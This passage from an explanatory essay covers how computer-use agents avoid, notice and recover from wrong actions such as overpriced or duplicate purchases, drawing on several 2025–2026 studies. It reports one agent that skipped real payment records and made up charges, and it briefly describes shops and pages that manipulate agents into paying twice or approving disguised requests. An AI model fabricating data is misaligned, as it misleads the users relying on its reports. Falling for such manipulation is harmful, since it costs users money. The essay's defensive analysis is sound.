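The page showed £24 when the agent read it. While the model was thinking, the price rose to £34. When the call arrives, the shop's server works out the current total and compares it with the limit. It places the order only if

$$\text{total}(s_u) \le 30$$

where s_u is the state at the moment of the charge. The server has to hold the price fixed while it compares and charges, so that nothing can change in between. Here the condition is false, so the server charges nothing and returns the reason, along with the new price of £34. The agent can then look for another kettle or ask the user.

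| What happened while the model was thinking | Click on "Buy" | Call with conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Buys at £24 | Buys at £24 |
| The price rose to £28 | Buys at £28 | Buys at £28 |
| The price rose to £34 | Buys at £34 | Refuses and reports £34 |
| A script ticked the £6-a-month plan | Buys the kettle and the plan | Buys only the kettle |

The empty list of extras is necessary because the price limit alone would allow the plan. The kettle and the plan's first month cost exactly £30 together. The total should also include delivery, or the shop could keep the kettle at £24 and add £9 for postage.

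The order still goes through if the price rises to £28, whereas a check that reacts to any change on the page would cancel it. The browser features proposed earlier, which would freeze part of a page or make a click conditional, could enforce a limit on the displayed price, but the server's price is what matters.

WebMCP doesn't provide this protection automatically, because its functions run in the page. If the page's script compares the price with the limit and then sends an ordinary order, the price can still change before the order reaches the server, so the script has to send the limit with the order. A schema that requires `max_total` to be a number doesn't ensure that the server enforces it.

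A dishonest shop could still accept the limit and charge £34, but it would be breaking a condition it had agreed to, and could no longer claim that the price had simply changed. To block the overcharge, the limit has to be enforced by something the shop doesn't control, such as a payment card that declines anything above £30.

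## Noticing and undoing wrong actions

Few sites offer a purchase function with a price limit, so most agents still have to click, and some clicks go wrong despite a check beforehand. The perception-action loop gives the agent a second chance, because its next observation may show what the last action did. To use that chance, the agent goes through four steps:

1. **Predict.** Before it clicks "Buy", it writes down what should change.
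2. **Observe.** It looks at the page again after the click.
3. **Compare.** It checks the new page against the prediction.
4. **Respond.** It continues, retries, goes back or asks the user.

The prediction has to be specific, such as "One blue kettle, £24", because "The page will say 'Order placed'" would also fit the accidental order for two kettles.

### What the comparison can find

| Finding | On the kettle page | Sensible response |
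|---|---|---|
| Nothing happened | The page looks the same after the click on "Buy" | Wait and look again before clicking a second time |
| The wrong thing happened | The order page lists two kettles | Cancel the order before doing anything else |
| The right thing happened for the wrong reason | The agent tries to untick the protection plan and misses, but the offer expires and the box clears by itself | Continue, but don't trust the same click next time |

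An unchanged screen is the easiest of these to detect, since a program can compare two screenshots without using a model. But the screen may be unchanged only because the shop's server is slow, in which case a second click could order a second kettle.

A screenshot can't show why the box cleared, so the agent needs evidence of the cause, such as a record of what the browser sent to the shop. Agents can also recover from an error without showing that they noticed it. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. Agents recovered from 725 of these errors, including 172 that they never visibly recognised.

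The screen can also look right when the underlying state is wrong. For example, *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a configuration file that changes without altering the screenshot. The paper therefore counts an earlier state as restored only if the screen matches and the remaining actions from a successful run still complete the task. This check works on a test machine, but replaying the remaining actions in a live shop would place a real order.

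### Learning to recognise a mistake

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Reflection*, trained an 8-billion-parameter phone agent to verify its actions, undo mistakes and try something else. Recordings of successful runs contain few mistakes, so the researchers created some. They simulated actions that did nothing by inserting a useless tap before a correct one, and actions that led to the wrong screen by rewriting the user's request so that a recorded step became a mistake.

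They tested verification by giving models two consecutive screenshots and a purpose, and asking whether the action between them had achieved it:

| Model | Recognised failed actions | Recognised successful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.1% | 74.5% |
| After ordinary training on screens | 21.6% | 94.4% |
| With reflection tasks added | 93.5% | 81.6% |

Ordinary training made the model accept nearly every action. The reflection tasks corrected this, but the model then rejected 18.4% of successful actions. Half the actions in the test had failed, far more than in normal use. If 50 of 1,000 actions fail, this model would catch 47 of them but also reject 175 successful ones, so about four in five of its alarms would be false.

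Reflection training also helped the agent complete whole tasks. On the harder tasks in the researchers' own phone environment, the agent succeeded 14.6% of the time without reflection data, 23.6% with it, and 34.7% when it also practised correcting its own errors.

The training data assumes that pressing "back" restores the previous screen. It may do so, but the order for two kettles would still stand.

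### Recovering from an agent's own errors

In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested recovery from errors that agents had really made. They collected failed runs on OSWorld, located the action that caused each failure and removed any unrelated mistakes before it. They then replayed the run to a chosen point after the error and let an agent take over, with the earlier steps as its own history. There are 1,216 such cases. The paper describes the starting point "depth 0" in two incompatible ways, so this table begins one step after the error:

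| Agent | Noticed the error on taking over | Success, 1 step after | Success, 5 steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 33.9% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.1 with a separate model to locate targets | 34.6% | 44.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 37.2% | 25.9% |
| RoTS-32B | 58.8% | 41.8% | 33.2% |

The two versions of GPT 5.1 noticed errors about equally often, but the one with help locating targets recovered far more often. An agent that clicks inaccurately will also struggle to undo a wrong click. The version with help completed more tasks than it noticed errors in, even though Bu and colleagues call awareness a prerequisite for recovery. The agent may have noticed some errors later, or recovered without recognising them.

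To train their own model, RoTS-32B, the researchers ran each practice task several times, then repeatedly branched off from those runs. They restarted successful runs at points where the agent often chose badly, to find new mistakes, and restarted failed runs at the error with advice on how to recover. In a smaller experiment, adding examples of recovery from agents' mistakes gave 18.8% success on OSWorld, compared with 16.1% for examples based on people's mistakes. Success peaked at 21.4% when a tenth of the training steps involved reflection, but fell to 14.8% at three tenths, lower than with no reflection. The researchers also saw agents waste steps on needless reflection.

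In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 619 failures on office tasks that averaged more than 60 steps, and found that the errors stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps. In one run, the agent skipped seven real payment records and made up the charges. The false figures ended up in a saved memo and, 50 steps later, in the draft of a post, so correcting only the post would have left the memo wrong.

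When agents took over their own failed runs, GPT 5.5 recovered in 21.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 23.7%. No agent recovered 25 steps after the error, when the screenshot of the error was no longer among the 20 the model could see. However, the stronger models had few failed runs. GPT 5.5, for example, failed only 27 tasks.

The agents' main difficulty was finding the error. When they were told only that something had gone wrong, they improved about a third as much as when they were also told where. In 67% of attempts that involved several applications, the agent never returned to the application where the error began. Training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on recoveries raised its success rate by ten percentage points from almost zero, but it still fixed no errors that were 20 or more steps old.

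Duan and colleagues report much better figures, with agents recovering from 52% of errors, but the two groups counted different errors. Hu and colleagues counted only uncorrected errors that ruined the task, while Duan and colleagues counted every error, including a click on the wrong field that the agent corrected at once. Recovery took a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on the web, although one recovery took 78. Fixing only some errors didn't help much. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

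### Going back

An agent that has noticed a mistake can correct it from its current state or return to an earlier one. Bang and colleagues found that agents rarely return unless instructed to. A separate instruction to restore a given earlier state raised the success rate of attempts to return by about 18 percentage points on average.

Better recovery didn't always mean better results on whole tasks. With a recovery step added, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.3% to 71.8% on OSWorld and Qwen3.5-9B from 38.8% to 41.6%, but EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. The differences are small and the averages come from only two runs, so this is weak evidence of either benefit or harm. The failures suggest how recovery could cause harm. After one imperfect restoration, a terminal window covered the font menu, but the agent continued as if the menu were still open.

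Going back is harder still when an action is irreversible. Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, built a web agent that explores several routes through a site. It proposes a few actions on each page, tries the most promising, and returns to an earlier page if another route looks better. It treats irreversible actions differently:

1. **Before acting**, it marks most button clicks, and the Enter key, as possibly destructive. Links and buttons such as "search" count as safe. It tends to leave destructive actions until later.
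2. **After acting**, it inspects the browser's requests. A GET request normally only fetches data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE usually change something on the server.
3. **If the action changed something**, it discards every earlier page as a place to return to and continues from the current one.
4. **To go back**, it opens a second tab, jumps to the nearest saved address and repeats the steps from there. It compares each page with its stored copy and gives up if they differ.

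Using GPT-4o, the agent completed 54.6% of WebArena tasks, and about 40% of its successes involved going back at least once. But the ability to go back wasn't enough. On a subset of 155 tasks, adding a simple search lowered success from 54.8% to 51.6%. Better rules for choosing actions, including when to risk a destructive one, raised it to 58.7%. Trying to go back in a second tab raised it to 60.0%, a gain of only two tasks.

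The first test is cautious, since only about 37% of the actions it marked beforehand turned out to be destructive. It could still miss a link that deletes something. The second test can detect that clicking "Buy" has sent an order, but it can't undo the order. The researchers also warn that on highly dynamic sites the stored pages may never match, and the agent then can't go back.

### The same task ten times

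An agent that has completed a task once may fail it the next time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but all ten times on only about 36%, which leaves about 42% where it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

If a task succeeds in c of n runs, they estimate the chance that k runs would all succeed as

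$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and average this over all tasks. For a task that succeeds in eight runs out of ten, the chance that three runs all succeed is 56/120, or 47%.

Cosmetic changes to the screen made some agents less consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 61.2% of tasks in all three runs when the screens were identical, but 55.7% when two of the three runs had cosmetic changes. Removing the randomness from models' word choice helped two models and hurt a third.

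Retrying helped more, but the agent had outside help in deciding when to retry. The benchmark told it whether it had failed, and it could try again up to five times. In a stronger version, a simulated user also explained what was wrong:

| Agent | One attempt | Clearer instructions | Told only that it failed | Told what was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
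| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

An agent in a user's browser has no benchmark score to show that it failed, so these gains are closer to an upper limit than to what self-checking would achieve. The clearer instructions also drew on the benchmark's scoring rules, but they still suggest that some failures come from ambiguous requests, which an agent can't resolve by checking the screen.

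### What a check is worth

Let q be the chance that an action is wrong, d the share of wrong actions that a check catches, L the loss if nobody catches one, R the cost of putting it right once caught, and c the cost of the check. Ignoring false alarms, the check is worth making if

$$q\,d\,(L - R) > c$$

A check before the click keeps R low because the agent hasn't acted yet. A check afterwards can have a lower c because the agent needs the next screenshot anyway.

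Suppose a second of the user's time is worth 1p, 5% of actions are wrong, and a check either before or after an action catches 90% of the wrong ones. Checking before costs 3p and checking after costs 1p. If the check before stops an action, choosing again costs 6p.

The reversible action is a click that opens a product page. A wrong page costs 10p to put right if the agent notices straight away and 60p if it doesn't. The payment is an order. A wrong one costs £8 to return if the agent notices and £20 if it doesn't. All of these figures are invented, and the last row assumes that the two checks miss different mistakes:

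| Checks | Expected cost, reversible click | Expected cost, payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0p | 100p |
| Before only | 3.6p | 13.3p |
| After only | 1.8p | 47p |
| Both | 4.3p | 8.9p |

For the reversible click, checking afterwards is enough. Checking beforehand would be worth the delay only if more than 6.2% of clicks were wrong. For the payment, checking beforehand is worth the delay once 0.17% of payments are wrong, and checking both before and after is the best option.

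If the payment can't be recovered, R equals L and checking afterwards saves no money on that payment, though it may prevent another mistaken one. Asking the user takes longer. If asking costs 30p and catches every remaining mistake, adding it to both checks is worthwhile when an unnoticed mistake would cost more than about £130. This assumes that returns still cost 40% of the loss.

False alarms can make checking cost more than never checking. If each false alarm wastes 10p, checking after a reversible click would cost 3.4p at the error rates of Wu and colleagues' trained model.

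### Objections and replies

**The model that misread the screen also checks the result.** If it mistook the two-kettle button for "Buy", it may misread the order page too, so it needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the browser's requests, the order confirmation or the card account. The separate image and text channels described earlier apply the same principle. The source also has to be independent of anyone who might deceive the agent. For example, the agent can check a dishonest shop's order page against the bank's record, which the shop doesn't control.

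**Every check needs an observation and often a model call.** A program can detect an unchanged screen with little computation, so the agent can save model calls for checking actions that are hard to undo. Duan and colleagues suggest intervening only when an agent seems unlikely to recover by itself. Their trained predictor found 59% to 75% of the errors that agents failed to fix, depending on the model. They didn't test whether intervening based on its predictions improved results. Waiting for the agent to recover is reasonable after it opens a wrong link but not after it makes a wrong payment, since the shop may dispatch the order in the meantime.

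**Retries can go on forever.** If a login code lasts 5 seconds and the agent always needs 6.5, every attempt will fail. Jiang and colleagues warn about this endless retrying. The agent should retry only if something has changed, and the harness should limit attempts and then ask the user to enter the code.

Agents are not good at escaping repetition on their own. Gan and colleagues forced phone agents through a repeating cycle of screens and then let them continue. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 74.2% to 61.9%, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's fell from 62.7% to 36.9%. A misplaced tap did less harm, lowering Claude's score to 69.9%. A harness can detect loops by counting repeated screens and actions, without asking the model whether it is stuck.

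**An attacker can exploit the recovery routine.** The Android attack relied on agents returning to their task, so the harness should treat an unexplained jump to another app as a warning. If the jump happens during a sensitive task, the harness should stop the agent and tell the user. An attacker could then halt the agent at will, but that is less harmful than triggering a purchase.

Asking the user for confirmation before an irreversible step helps only if the page can't approve or disguise the request. The harness should show the item, the total and the recipient in its own window, then check them again after the user approves. None of these studies measured how often users catch a mistake when an agent asks for confirmation. People who receive too many requests may approve them without reading.

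A shop could also take the payment but display "Payment failed, try again" to get the agent to pay twice. The agent's comparison would wrongly indicate a failure, so the agent should check the card account, or ask the user to, before paying again.
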